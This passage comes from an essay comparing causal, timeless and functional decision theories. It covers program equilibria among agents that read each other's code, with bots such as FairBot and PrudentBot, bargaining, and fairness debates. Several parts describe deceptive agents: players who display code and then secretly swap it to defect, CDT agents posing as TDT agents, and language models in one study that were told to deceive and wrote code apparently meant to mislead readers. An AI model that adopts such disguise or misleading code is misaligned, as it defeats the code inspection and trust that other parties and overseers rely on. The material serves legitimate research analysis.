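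Updatelessness doesn't help much, for the reason Demski gave. In the 2010 version of chicken, two updateless drivers will crash if each starts out thinking the other has a 10% chance of driving on, because each drives on when that chance is below 2/11.

Yudkowsky has suggested a way to limit the damage when two people have different ideas of fairness. Each starts with the division they consider fair, then makes a series of offers that are worse for themselves and slightly worse for the other side too. They meet in the middle, at an outcome that wastes something but is better than a fight. Nobody gains by starting with a bigger demand. DiGiovanni agrees that the procedure works for players who accept it, but describes one who might not. Clippy, an AI with goals opposed to ours, expects its opponent, Friendly, to back down if the alternative is a damaging fight. If Clippy accepts the procedure,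 Friendly has less to fear and may demand more, so Clippy refuses. Friendly could promise not to demand more, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had refused.

A commenter replied that CDT agents would either avoid the bargaining problems by committing in advance to behave as the new theories recommend, or do worse than agents who follow those theories. DiGiovanni answered that a commitment helps if others see it and respond to it, but it doesn't give a player a reason to be fair to someone who committed without seeing it. He added that even agents who follow the new theories have an incentive to stop their choices from depending on each other's if they expect the other side to concede.

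The commenter also argued that players can have reasons to moderate their demands even if they don't think alike. You might know that the other side will reject a high demand, or expect most players you meet to accept only a roughly fair division. DiGiovanni replied that the first argument also works in reverse, because a player committed to a high demand could expect you to recognize the commitment and give in. If you think some players are committed to high demands, always insisting on a fair share is risky too.

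Players still have some reason to make fair demands if they expect most others to accept only a roughly fair division. DiGiovanni doesn't expect greedy demands to be normal, because more kinds of players will accept fair ones, and he thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict. But he thinks people are overconfident when they believe a shared decision theory guarantees this.

Classical game theory doesn't choose between the equilibria of chicken either, so the objection doesn't show that the classical theory is better than the new ones. It does count against claims that the new theories have solved a problem that game theory left unsolved. In a later comment on his own post, DiGiovanni called equilibrium a misleading way to think about games. Someone who agrees with him could follow Kadane and Larkey and form beliefs about a particular opponent from the available evidence.

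## Players that can read each other's programs

If the opponent is a computer program, a player's evidence may include its source code. Wei Dai wrote on LessWrong that Yudkowsky had made a good case against the basic assumptions of game theory, or at least that they will fail once superintelligent AIs know each other's source code. The assumption most obviously at risk is that A can find a best response by holding B's action fixed, because if B reads A's code before acting, B can respond to any change in it.

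We can test this claim by treating the programs as the strategies. Each player submits a program that takes the text of the other player's program as input and outputs a move in the original game.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, starts from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. He applies this to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Tennenholtz's program compares the text of the two submitted programs, then cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise.

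Here is the game with only three programs to choose from:

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Cooperate with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| Always defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Cooperate with a copy | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If both players submit Tennenholtz's program, they get 3 each. If one player switches to any other program, including one that isn't in the table, the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. The pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium.

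Nash's definition of equilibrium is unchanged, but the strategy held fixed is now a program, which can give different outputs for different inputs. Dai was right that analysing only the original two-by-two game leads to the wrong prediction about these players. The usual solution concept applies to a larger game in which the strategies are programs.

Game theorists had considered such players about two decades before LessWrong existed. According to *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard both described programs in the 1980s that behave like Tennenholtz's. Ken Binmore also imagined players exchanging their code before a game, though he still thought cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was irrational.

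Tennenholtz proves a much more general result, similar to the "folk theorems" for repeated games. A program equilibrium can produce any combination of strategies, randomised or not, that gives each player at least as much as they would get if all the others tried to minimise that player's payoff. Everyone submits the same program, which plays its player's part in the combination if all the texts match and punishes any player whose text is different.

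In this prisoner's dilemma, the punishment is defection, which limits the other player to a payoff of at most 1. An equilibrium can therefore be very unequal. Suppose the shared program makes Ann cooperate for certain and Bob cooperate with probability 0.4. On average, Ann gets 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and Bob gets 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2. Ann can't do better by submitting a different program, because she would then get at most 1.

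Matching texts is also a fragile way to cooperate. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding a comment to one copy makes the programs defect, although comments have no effect on how a program runs. Programs by two people who had never spoken would cooperate only if both people happened to write exactly the same text.

### Cooperation by proof

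Barasz and colleagues wanted programs to respond to what an opponent does, however that opponent's code is written. Their simplest program, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can also express statements about programs and proofs. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

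FairBot's behavior against another FairBot is less obvious. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate, and the other's choice depends on what it can prove about the first. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent with the code.

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, gives the answer. Suppose a formal system such as Peano arithmetic can prove that if a certain statement has a proof in the system, then the statement is true. The theorem says that the system can then prove the statement itself. The system can therefore prove this conditional only for statements it can prove anyway.

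Barasz and colleagues apply the theorem to two FairBots, Ann's and Bob's:

1. If there is a proof that Bob's program cooperates, Ann's program will find it and cooperate. The same is true with the names exchanged.
2. A proof that both programs cooperate would give a proof that each of them does.
3. So if there is a proof that both programs cooperate, both will cooperate.
4. This reasoning uses only the programs' code and elementary facts about proofs, so Peano arithmetic can carry it out and prove the conditional in step 3.
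5. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can therefore prove that both programs cooperate.
6. Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.

The programs don't have to be copies. They can be written in different programming languages and, in many cases, use different axioms. A real program can't search forever, but two FairBots that check only proofs up to a certain length still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

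Two FairBots are also in equilibrium. If Ann replaces hers with another program and Bob's FairBot cooperates with it, her program must be cooperating too, so she gets 3 as before. If Bob's FairBot defects, she gets at most 1.

A program could reverse FairBot's rule and cooperate unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. By the same theorem, two such programs defect against each other, even though their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settles what happens when this program meets a FairBot with the same limit on proof length. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and every proof into a proof of the same length, so the two programs must do opposite things. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, it must be the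 one that defects, which gives it 5 and the other program 0.

FairBot also has a weakness, because it cooperates with a program that always cooperates and so gets 3 when it could have had 5. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against programs that always cooperate. To prove the second condition, it needs Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It needs the axiom because proving that FairBot defects means proving that FairBot's search for a proof fails, and every such search would succeed if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent.

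Barasz and colleagues defend defecting against an unconditional cooperator, though some readers may think it deserves better. They argue that many things could count as unconditional cooperators, including a cold virus that never mutates into something worse, and people don't repay such a virus by infecting their friends.

Limits on proof length make such reasoning harder. Duclaux and colleagues explain that proving that a search has failed may take more steps than the search allowed, and nobody knows in general how many more. So if an opponent cooperates only because its search found nothing, a FairBot with the same limit may or may not be able to prove that the opponent will cooperate. Some pairings of quite simple programs remain undecided for this reason.

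No program does best against every opponent. Whatever program you submit, someone could write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with every other program. Barasz and colleagues looked for a weaker sense in which PrudentBot might be optimal and found several obstacles. They also warn that their setting is artificial, because it assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of code and might require computations far too long to carry out.

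### Cooperation by simulation

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Running the opponent's program to see what it does seems easier. But two programs that simulate each other would never finish, just as two players in matching pennies can try to outguess each other forever.

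Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this problem with a simple program. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies what the opponent does. He compares it to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

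When two copies meet, each program in the chain of simulations has probability ε of ending the chain. The chance that the chain contains more than n programs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the average number is 1/ε. If ε is 0.05, the average is 20, and the chain is longer than 100 only about 0.6% of the time. The last program cooperates without simulating its opponent. The program simulating it cooperates in response, and so on back to the real player, so two copies always cooperate.

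Suppose one player submits a program that always defects instead. Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability ε and otherwise sees the defection and defects too. The defector's expected payoff is

5ε + 1 × (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε.

This is no more than the payoff of 3 from cooperating if ε is at most ½. With ε = 0.05, the defector gets 1.2.

But an opponent that defects only occasionally is harder to deter. Suppose it defects with probability p each time anyone runs it. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability 1 − (1 − ε)p, and the opponent's expected payoff is

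3 + p(3ε − 1) − (1 − ε)p².

If ε is above ⅓, the opponent can expect more than 3 by defecting with a small probability p. With ε = 0.4, for example, an opponent that always defects gets 2.6, but one that defects a sixth of the time gets about 3.02. For these payoffs, two copies of Oesterheld's program are in equilibrium only if ε is at most ⅓. The opponent can't deliberately cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game, because it receives the same input in both.

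A simulating program can cooperate with an opponent that has different code and doesn't itself use simulation. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld's program also cooperates with FairBot. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for simulating programs that can all read the same random numbers. They also show that without shared random numbers, simulating programs can't reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows for programs that match texts. One reason to expect this limit is that a simulation then shows only one thing a randomising opponent might do, and the opponent may do something else in the real game.

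### Code that can change, and plans that leak

All these results assume that players can't change their code after displaying it, a condition that a critic of the new theories set in 2010. Suppose Ann shows Bob an exact copy of his Tennenholtz program and then secretly replaces it with one that defects. Bob's program cooperates, and Ann gets 5. If Bob foresees this, he has no reason to submit a program that relies on the displayed code, and both players face the original prisoner's dilemma again. The critic expected CDT agents to use this kind of deception, pretending to follow one of the new theories whenever it benefited them.

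Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this objection. Suppose that, for any program a player might submit and any move the player might want to make, there is a program that looks the same to the opponent and makes that move. If this holds for both players and neither randomises, the only equilibrium outcomes of the program game are those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection.

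The same problem arises if Bob can't read Ann's code but tests her program on a few examples. If a program can distinguish the examples from the real game, Ann can submit one that behaves well on the examples and defects in the game.

Players may also reveal something about their plans without showing any code. Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass, in *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2018), consider players who believe that a change of plan may leak. Suppose both players in our prisoner's dilemma plan to cooperate, and Ann thinks that if she switched to defecting, Bob would find out with probability q and defect as well. Switching is then worth

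q × 1 + (1 − q) × 5 = 5 − 4q,

which is no better than 3 if q is at least ½. A CDT agent can accept this reasoning, because the leak lets Ann's change of plan affect what Bob does. But someone has to say how likely a leak is, and both players may also plan to defect. If Ann then considers cooperating, a leak gives Bob no reason to join her.

Duclaux and colleagues study partial information with a set of eight programs that play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 in place of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each program receives a signal that gives a probability for each program the opponent might be, instead of the opponent's code. It adds up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with if it were sure of their identity, and cooperates if the total is high enough. Duclaux and colleagues call the required total the program's caution, and they measure transparency as the fraction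 of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes.

At each level of caution, full cooperation became possible in equilibrium once transparency reached a sharp threshold. With caution at 0.8 and signals based on how the programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but a fully cooperative equilibrium existed at 0.48. With caution at 0.5, the threshold was only 0.14, or 0.07 if the signals were based on the programs' code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency. These figures depend on the eight programs and how the signals were constructed, so we can't infer from them how much real players would need to know about each other.

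### Who chooses the program

FairBot's cooperation is not a best response, because by the time it cooperates it has proved that its opponent will cooperate too, and defecting would yield 5 instead of 3. It is in the same position as Column in McClennen's game after Row has been open. In a program equilibrium, the person who submits FairBot is the one who chooses a best response, since the opponent's program would have defected against a program that takes the 5.

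The 2010 critic made the related point that a programmer and a program play different games, because the programmer decides at one time, with one set of goals and beliefs, and the program acts later with others. A theory that advises the programmer therefore isn't better than a theory that advises the program. A defender of the research replied that the critic could already get two AIs to cooperate by ordinary means, but that the research also aimed to design an AI that could cooperate without first having to rewrite its own way of making decisions.

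A designer can reasonably aim for that without rejecting CDT. Suppose a CDT agent has to submit a program and expects the other side to submit FairBot, PrudentBot, a program that always cooperates, or one that always defects. Against these, in that order, PrudentBot gets 3, 3, 5 and 1, while a program that always defects gets 1, 1, 5 and 1. The agent would submit PrudentBot even if its choice were no evidence about what the other side had submitted.

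The agent would still have to decide what to expect, and there are many equilibria. If Ann submits the matching program that gives both players 3 and Bob submits the lopsided one that gives him 4.2, the texts differ, so each gets 1. In the original prisoner's dilemma, the players had only one equilibrium and nothing to negotiate. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that when they extend their programs to other games, the players face a coordination or bargaining problem that the programs don't help solve. They leave open how three players who can read each other's code would divide a prize that they lose unless a majority agrees.

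One way to study which equilibrium players reach is to let successful programs spread. With full transparency, Duclaux and colleagues found that the equilibria of their eight-program game fall into three separate groups. In the first, both players always cooperate and each gets 2. In the second, both always defect and each gets 0. The third contains a single equilibrium, in which the players randomise among programs, both cooperate with probability 11/18, and each has an expected payoff of 1.5.

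They then simulated populations in which programs that earned more than average became more common. Every population they started from a random mix of the eight programs reached full cooperation. When they added two more programs, 97.5% did. In some populations only their version of FairBot remained, but in most, unconditional cooperators and a form of tit for tat remained too. This gives some reason to expect cooperation when many programmers copy successful programs. It is weaker evidence about two programmers who submit programs once, and it is limited to the programs the researchers chose.

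### Language models as programmers

Language models can now write the programs themselves. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models understand such code. They took 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public library and asked models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and informative class names removed, and 84% with every name in the code scrambled.

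*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of each other's programs, as a practical form of program equilibrium. Reading programs correctly 88% of the time could be enough to sustain cooperation if the mistakes are random. Suppose two programs each cooperate when a model judges the other to be a conditional cooperator, and each judgement has a 12% chance of being wrong. With prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, they get about 2.87 each on average, while a program that always defects gets 1.48 against one of them. But an opponent could look for code that the model misreads, and accuracy on programs from a public library doesn't show how often that would succeed.

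Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi K2 play each other. In each of ten stages, each copy wrote a program, and the two programs played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with those same payoffs. Before writing its next program, each copy could read its opponent's previous one and see how the games had gone. The researchers told some copies simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. They repeated the experiment ten times.

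The programs used their opponent's code most in the first stage and much less after that. They also became simpler as the models settled on versions of tit for tat. Between stages, the models still responded to each other's programs. GPT-4o, which the researchers used as a judge, classified only 9.9% of the later strategies as unrelated to the opponent's previous program.

These results are weak evidence that language models can find the equilibria that Tennenholtz described. Programs that meet for ten rounds can cooperate by responding to each other's moves, without reading any code, and most of these programs seem to have done that. A one-round experiment would be a better test. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite a 2020 study by Adrian Hutter in which transparent agents trained by reinforcement learning did not reach cooperative equilibria.

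Models told to deceive made the most attempts to exploit their opponents, and they were the only ones that often wrote code that seemed intended to mislead a reader. They gained little from it, and every type of model earned most against the ones told not to deceive. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to simulate which types would spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of non-deceivers was stable, but so was a population of deceivers. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and can reduce each other's payoffs by taking coins of the wrong colour, the models told only to maximise their payoff replaced both other types.

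## How to judge a claim that one theory does better

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner could compare what their models earned because every type of model played the same games against the same range of opponents. People who claim that TDT or FDT does better than CDT often compare agents in different situations. Five questions help to reveal this, and the stranded hitchhiker can illustrate each.

1. Are both agents playing the same game? A hitchhiker who can sign a binding contract has an option that other hitchhikers lack.
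2. Do the others have the same information about each agent? If the driver can read only one hitchhiker's intentions, the difference in their fortunes may be due to the driver.
3. Do both agents face the same opponents? A hitchhiker who meets only trusting drivers will do well under any theory.
4. Are we judging both at the same moment? In the desert, a policy of paying looks better. In town, refusing does.
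5. Is the advice meant for the same person? Someone who builds a robot to cross the desert should build one that pays. That doesn't settle what the robot has most reason to do once it is in town.

### Perplexed and the defenders of TDT

A critic using the name Perplexed raised most of these questions on LessWrong in 2010. One defender answered the complaint about an extra channel of information with Newcomb's problem, where one-boxers earn more even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance, and said that such accuracy seemed realistic. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks predictors are fantasy. But Perplexed also objected that the channel favours one side, because a TDT agent benefits when others can see what kind of agent it is, and a CDT agent cannot use the channel.

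The defenders accepted part of this, and suggested asking what a CDT agent would commit to if it had the channel too. Perplexed replied that the CDT agent would pretend to be a TDT agent that keeps its commitments, whenever that benefited it. It would also track how many self-described TDT agents were genuine, and adjust its expectations. Perplexed then challenged the defenders to explain why this broke the rules when inventing a deception-free channel didn't. The only reply referred Perplexed to Yudkowsky's paper.

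The answer surely depends on what information the channel carries. A predictor that accurately simulates the agent in front of the boxes will detect any plan to take both, so pretending can't work. An opponent that hears only promises, or reads code that the agent can later replace, is easier to fool. Anyone who claims that TDT wins therefore has to say what the predictor or opponent observes, and give CDT agents the same opportunity to mislead it.

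Perplexed also held that advice to a programmer isn't advice to the program. A defender asked where to draw the line, since a programmer ultimately determines every decision a program makes. Perplexed answered that the two choose at different times, with different goals and knowledge. Perplexed had said earlier that advising an agent is pointless unless we treat it as free, and that treating it as free is compatible with determinism. That seems right, and it means we can advise the programmer or the program, as long as we don't count the programmer's gains as evidence about what the program should do.

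The distinction blurs if a program can rewrite itself, because it is then its own programmer. One defender argued for developing TDT on the grounds that a CDT agent that foresaw a problem like the hitchhiker's would change how it makes decisions, and might damage its goals in the process. Another defender doubted the danger, arguing that a capable CDT agent could safely turn itself into something like a TDT agent, though it would still reason as CDT does about anything settled before the change.

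### Fair problems

Perplexed suspected that no theory could pass the defenders' test. Yudkowsky wanted a theory to be reflectively consistent, meaning that it never gives its followers a reason to abandon it for another. CDT fails this test, since a CDT agent that expects to meet Newcomb's predictor would want to become a one-boxer first. A defender called reflective consistency a minimum requirement, one that some terrible theories would also meet. But Perplexed thought that for any theory, one could describe a predictor that makes its followers regret following it, much as the diagonal argument in mathematics shows that any list of real numbers leaves some out.

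Another participant gave the example of a choice between $1,000,000 and a slap in the face with a wet fish. Any sensible theory recommends the money. But ten minutes ago a predictor simulated your choice, and it will give a far larger prize to anyone who chose the fish. The rule "always choose the fish" then does better than every sensible theory.

A defender replied that no such problem exists if two conditions hold. The outcome must depend only on what the agent chooses, not on how it reaches its choice, and the agent must know the whole problem when it chooses. The fish problem breaks the second condition, because nobody told the agent about the larger prize. An agent that knew about it would choose the fish.

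The other participant objected that an agent would then need some idea of how likely such hidden predictors are. The defender agreed that this probability matters but considered it part of the problem's description, not the decision theory. This reply defends a theory's answers to fully described problems, but it doesn't support a forecast that the theory's followers will end up richer, because that depends on which predictors they meet.

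In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use the first condition to defend one-boxing. They accept that one can always invent a problem that rewards a bad theory. "Alphabetical decision theory", for example, picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet, and it does well if a predictor rewards exactly the people who follow it. A causal decision theorist can say that Newcomb's predictor favours EDT and FDT agents in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to a forecast of the choice, whatever reasoning leads to that choice.

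We can test whether Newcomb's problem is fair in the defenders' sense by changing an agent's theory without changing its choice. Suppose a CDT agent would give up $2,000 to avoid touching box A. It takes only box B, and a predictor that follows the original rules fills that box. The problem is fair because the predictor responds to the agent's choice. If it left the box empty because the agent follows CDT, it would be punishing the agent for its theory.

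Wolfgang Schwarz, the decision theorist who wrote *On Functional Decision Theory*, refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and disputed their use of the idea of fairness. He quotes their claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals whenever the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its actual and counterfactual behaviour in the problem at hand. A causal decision theorist would say that Newcomb's problem fails this test, because the outcome also depends on what is in box B, which the agent can't control. An evidential decision theorist would measure dependence by evidence, by which EDT often does better than FDT. Everyone can agree that the predictor ignores the agent's theory and still disagree, as before, about whether the contents of the box depend on the agent's choice.

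### Counting the winnings

Yudkowsky and Soares judge a theory by "utility achieved", the average utility its followers could expect if they faced the problem repeatedly. By this measure, the best agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and chews the gum in Solomon's problem (or smokes, in the version they discuss). FDT recommends both choices. Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the standard defence of two-boxing, that the predictor rewards irrationality. They think this defence begs the question against a new theory, because the two sides disagree about whether one-boxing is irrational.

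Schwarz replies that who does better depends on what we count. Suppose the blackmailer threatens only people she expects to pay, and her forecasts are right 95% of the time for both payers and refusers.

| | Loss once threatened | Chance of a threat | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim who pays | $1,000 | 95% | $950 |
| Victim who refuses | $10,000 | 5% | $500 |

Refusers lose less on average, but anyone who has already received a threat loses less by paying. Schwarz accepts that an engineer who wants to build a successful agent should care about the average. He thinks a better test of a decision theory is whether it gives good results across a wide range of problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them, and by that test selfish CDT agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents. He admits he can't prove his test is the right one.

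A commenter on the review pointed out that FDT doesn't recommend refusing in every case. With the losses above, an FDT agent refuses only if the blackmailer's error rate is below 1/11, or about 9%. If she asks for $1, the rate has to be below about one in 10,000. Schwarz replied that if the blackmailer is reliable enough, FDT still recommends that the victim accept ruin when $1 would prevent it, and that this is the recommendation he finds absurd.

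He also thinks an engineer could more simply build a CDT agent with different tastes. A victim who would give up more than $9,000 to see the blackmailer fail will refuse to pay, and a blackmailer who can foresee this will leave him alone. A CDT agent that cares as much about its twin's prison sentence as about its own will stay silent. The commenter objected that this confuses goals with strategies, and so removes the standard for comparing decision theories. The objection is fair if the aim is to find the best theory for an agent with given goals. But it doesn't help someone who recommends FDT to engineers on the grounds that FDT agents are successful, since an engineer may be free to choose the goals too.

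### Success as an experiment

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, compares testing a decision theory to testing a drug. An experimenter varies one thing, controls for everything else and records the effect. If we vary the act and hold the forecast fixed, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more. If we instead vary people's theories before the predictor examines them, those whose theory recommends one-boxing usually get the million. MacDermott and colleagues' trials, in which an experimenter assigns either acts or rules, would give the same two results. Greene concludes that one-boxers and two-boxers who care about causal effects disagree about what to vary, not about how to define expected value.

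Greene sets three conditions for a proper comparison of theories: the agents have accurate beliefs, they can calculate without limit, and the rewards make no essential reference to the theory an agent follows. A demon that kills CDT agents is no evidence against CDT, just as we would learn nothing about a flu drug by poisoning everyone who took it. Newcomb's problem meets the last condition because the reward depends on whether the agent is predicted to take only one box.

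This standard doesn't favour EDT, whose followers take both boxes when the boxes are transparent and so usually get only $1,000. It also doesn't support one-boxing against every predictor, because the experiment has to begin when an agent could first adopt a theory. If the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, the agent's theory can't have influenced the forecast, and comparing one-boxers with two-boxers tests whatever produced the agents. Yudkowsky and Soares's FDT agent could still take one box if the forecast depends on the same decision function.

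An agent may also learn about the predictor too late to prepare. Greene criticises McClennen's theory of "resolute choice" for failing in this case. A resolute chooser sticks to a plan it has actually made, so it takes both boxes if it first hears of the predictor when it is already standing in front of them. A better theory would let an agent follow a plan it would have made if it had known earlier.

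Greene defends varying theories rather than acts by arguing that it is odd to regard rationality as a handicap. If two people have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, the more rational one should tend to do better. Many two-boxers don't share this intuition, though they accept that a one-boxing disposition pays. So the experiments can show which theory's followers earn more without showing that those followers act rationally.

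### One theory among others

Greene suspects that no theory is best in every appropriate experiment. The reason is clear when an agent's winnings depend on which theories other agents follow. Suppose a group has two TDT agents and one CDT agent. Two of them, chosen at random, play a prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Everyone knows how many agents follow each theory, but nobody can tell who is who.

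A TDT agent that plays is equally likely to meet the other TDT agent or the CDT agent. If its reasoning leads to cooperation, it expects a payoff of ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5. If its reasoning leads to defection, everyone defects and it gets 1. The TDT agents therefore cooperate, and the CDT agent defects and gets 5.

Each agent's theory is a best response to the others' theories, so neither TDT agent would gain by switching to CDT, even though the CDT agent earns more than three times as much as either of them. If one TDT agent switched, the other would have no fellow TDT agent to cooperate with, so everyone would defect and get 1. If the CDT agent switched to TDT, it would get 3 instead of 5. The ranking reverses if the agents can recognise each other, because the TDT agents then cooperate only with each other and average 2, while the CDT agent gets 1.

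Schwarz gives a stranger example, Procreation. I am deciding whether to have children, which would make me miserable. I have reason to believe my father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, I would probably not exist, and I would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore tells me to have children, while a CDT agent stays childless and happy.

One commenter objected that the CDT agent and the FDT agent face different payoffs in Procreation, because only the FDT agent risks not existing. We can correct for this by giving both agents a father who followed FDT. The CDT agent still has the better life, but he would not have been born if his father had also followed CDT. So he benefits from his father's use of FDT, much as the lone CDT agent benefits from its two neighbours.

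### Topper's simulation

Topper used an evolutionary simulation to compare the theories. In his prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 7 each and two defectors get 4 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. The population begins with equal numbers of FDT agents, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors. The defectors represent CDT agents, which always defect when they play once. Before choosing, each agent sees a signal of its opponent's type. The signal is right 90% of the time and otherwise indicates one of the other two types at random.

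An FDT agent that sees an FDT signal cooperates, because its opponent is probably an FDT agent that has seen the same signal and will make the same choice. After any other signal, it defects. In the first generation, FDT agents average 6.8, CDT agents 6.1 and cooperators 3.1.

Topper then let a population of 10,000 evolve for 750 generations. In each generation, he paired the agents at random 100 times, copied 1% of them (favouring high earners), removed 1% (favouring low earners), and assigned a random type to 0.1%. FDT agents came to dominate, even when CDT agents began with a large majority. Without the random changes of type, though, that majority stayed at about nine to one. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents always defected and spread no faster than CDT agents. They began to gain an advantage at about 65%.

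No agent in this simulation can disguise its type, so Perplexed's objection applies. If the defectors could send the FDT signal as often as FDT agents do, an agent that saw this signal in the first generation would assign a probability of only about 49% that its opponent was an FDT agent. Its own cooperation would then raise the chance that the opponent cooperates by about 44 percentage points. The opponent's cooperation raises the agent's payoff by 6, so the expected gain from cooperating would be about 2.6. Cooperating also lowers its payoff by 3, so the agent would defect. FDT and CDT agents would both average 6.

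The simulation also arguably breaks the defenders' own fairness rule, because the signal reveals an agent's type rather than its choice. A CDT agent that cooperated because it cared about its opponent would still look like a defector, so FDT agents would defect against it.

Topper's second simulation avoids that problem. Each agent faces two transparent boxes, one containing $1,000 and the other either $10,000 or nothing. A predictor with 99% accuracy puts in the $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind. FDT agents average $9,910 and CDT agents $1,100, so FDT spreads quickly. But a two-boxer would predict the same result. The simulation counts everything an agent earns because of its disposition, including what it earns through the predictor's response, and nobody disputes that agents disposed to take one box earn more.

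In a third game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and tries to get close to two-thirds of the average. A third of the agents choose at random. Topper's FDT agents assume that other FDT agents will choose the same number as they do. His CDT agents leave other CDT agents out of their estimate of the average. In the first round, FDT agents choose 21.05, which is exactly two-thirds of the average, and CDT agents choose 23.68. The two groups form their beliefs about the average differently, so the game doesn't test their decision theories. A CDT agent can predict what similar agents will choose without thinking that it causes their choices. If Topper's CDT agents did this, both groups would choose 20 and be exactly right. Topper concedes that his model of CDT agents in this game is "perhaps rather shallow".

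### Theories of commitment

The new theories and CDT may address different questions. Paul Christiano, who worked on both FairBot and reflective oracles, attributes much of academic philosophers' lack of interest in the new theories to a disagreement about what decision theory is for and what words like "right" mean. One writer sympathetic to FDT has suggested presenting it as "commitment theory". Decision theory would then cover which acts are rational, and commitment theory would cover how an agent should bind its future self, even to acts that will be irrational when the time comes. An agent that resolves now to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance behaves much like an FDT agent, without having to claim that a choice can change the past.

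The philosopher Will MacAskill devised a case that shows how much harm such a resolution could do. In one version, you have to take one of two boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, which you can see, and taking it means burning to death. Taking the right box will cover your home in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb in the left box because it predicted that you would take the right one. If it had predicted that you would take the left box, it would have put no bomb there. You are the last person alive and will never meet another predictor, but FDT still recommends the left box.

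This policy is reasonable when judged in advance. Taking the right box almost certainly means hours of cleaning, while taking the left box carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death, and people accept greater risks to save a few hours. A causal decision theorist can therefore agree that you should have committed to the left box before the prediction.

The two sides still disagree about what to do once you can see the bomb. If nothing physically prevents you from taking the right box, a causal decision theorist says to take it. The sympathetic writer says to take the left box out of loyalty to your past self, and treats whether anyone could bring themselves to do so as a psychological question. Yudkowsky and Soares make the stronger claim that their FDT agent needs no prior commitment, because it can rationally adopt the best disposition on the spot.

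Describing the subject as commitment also doesn't help someone who learns of the predictor only after it has made its forecast. A resolution made then can't causally affect the forecast, but FDT still recommends one-boxing. The sympathetic writer thinks this hardly matters for humans, because nobody has predicted us closely enough to distinguish people who would make such a resolution from people who already followed FDT.

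An agent also has to work out which commitments would have been good, which requires knowing what depends on them. Before a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, a CDT agent would privately commit to defecting and an EDT agent to cooperating, for the same reasons they choose differently when they can't commit.
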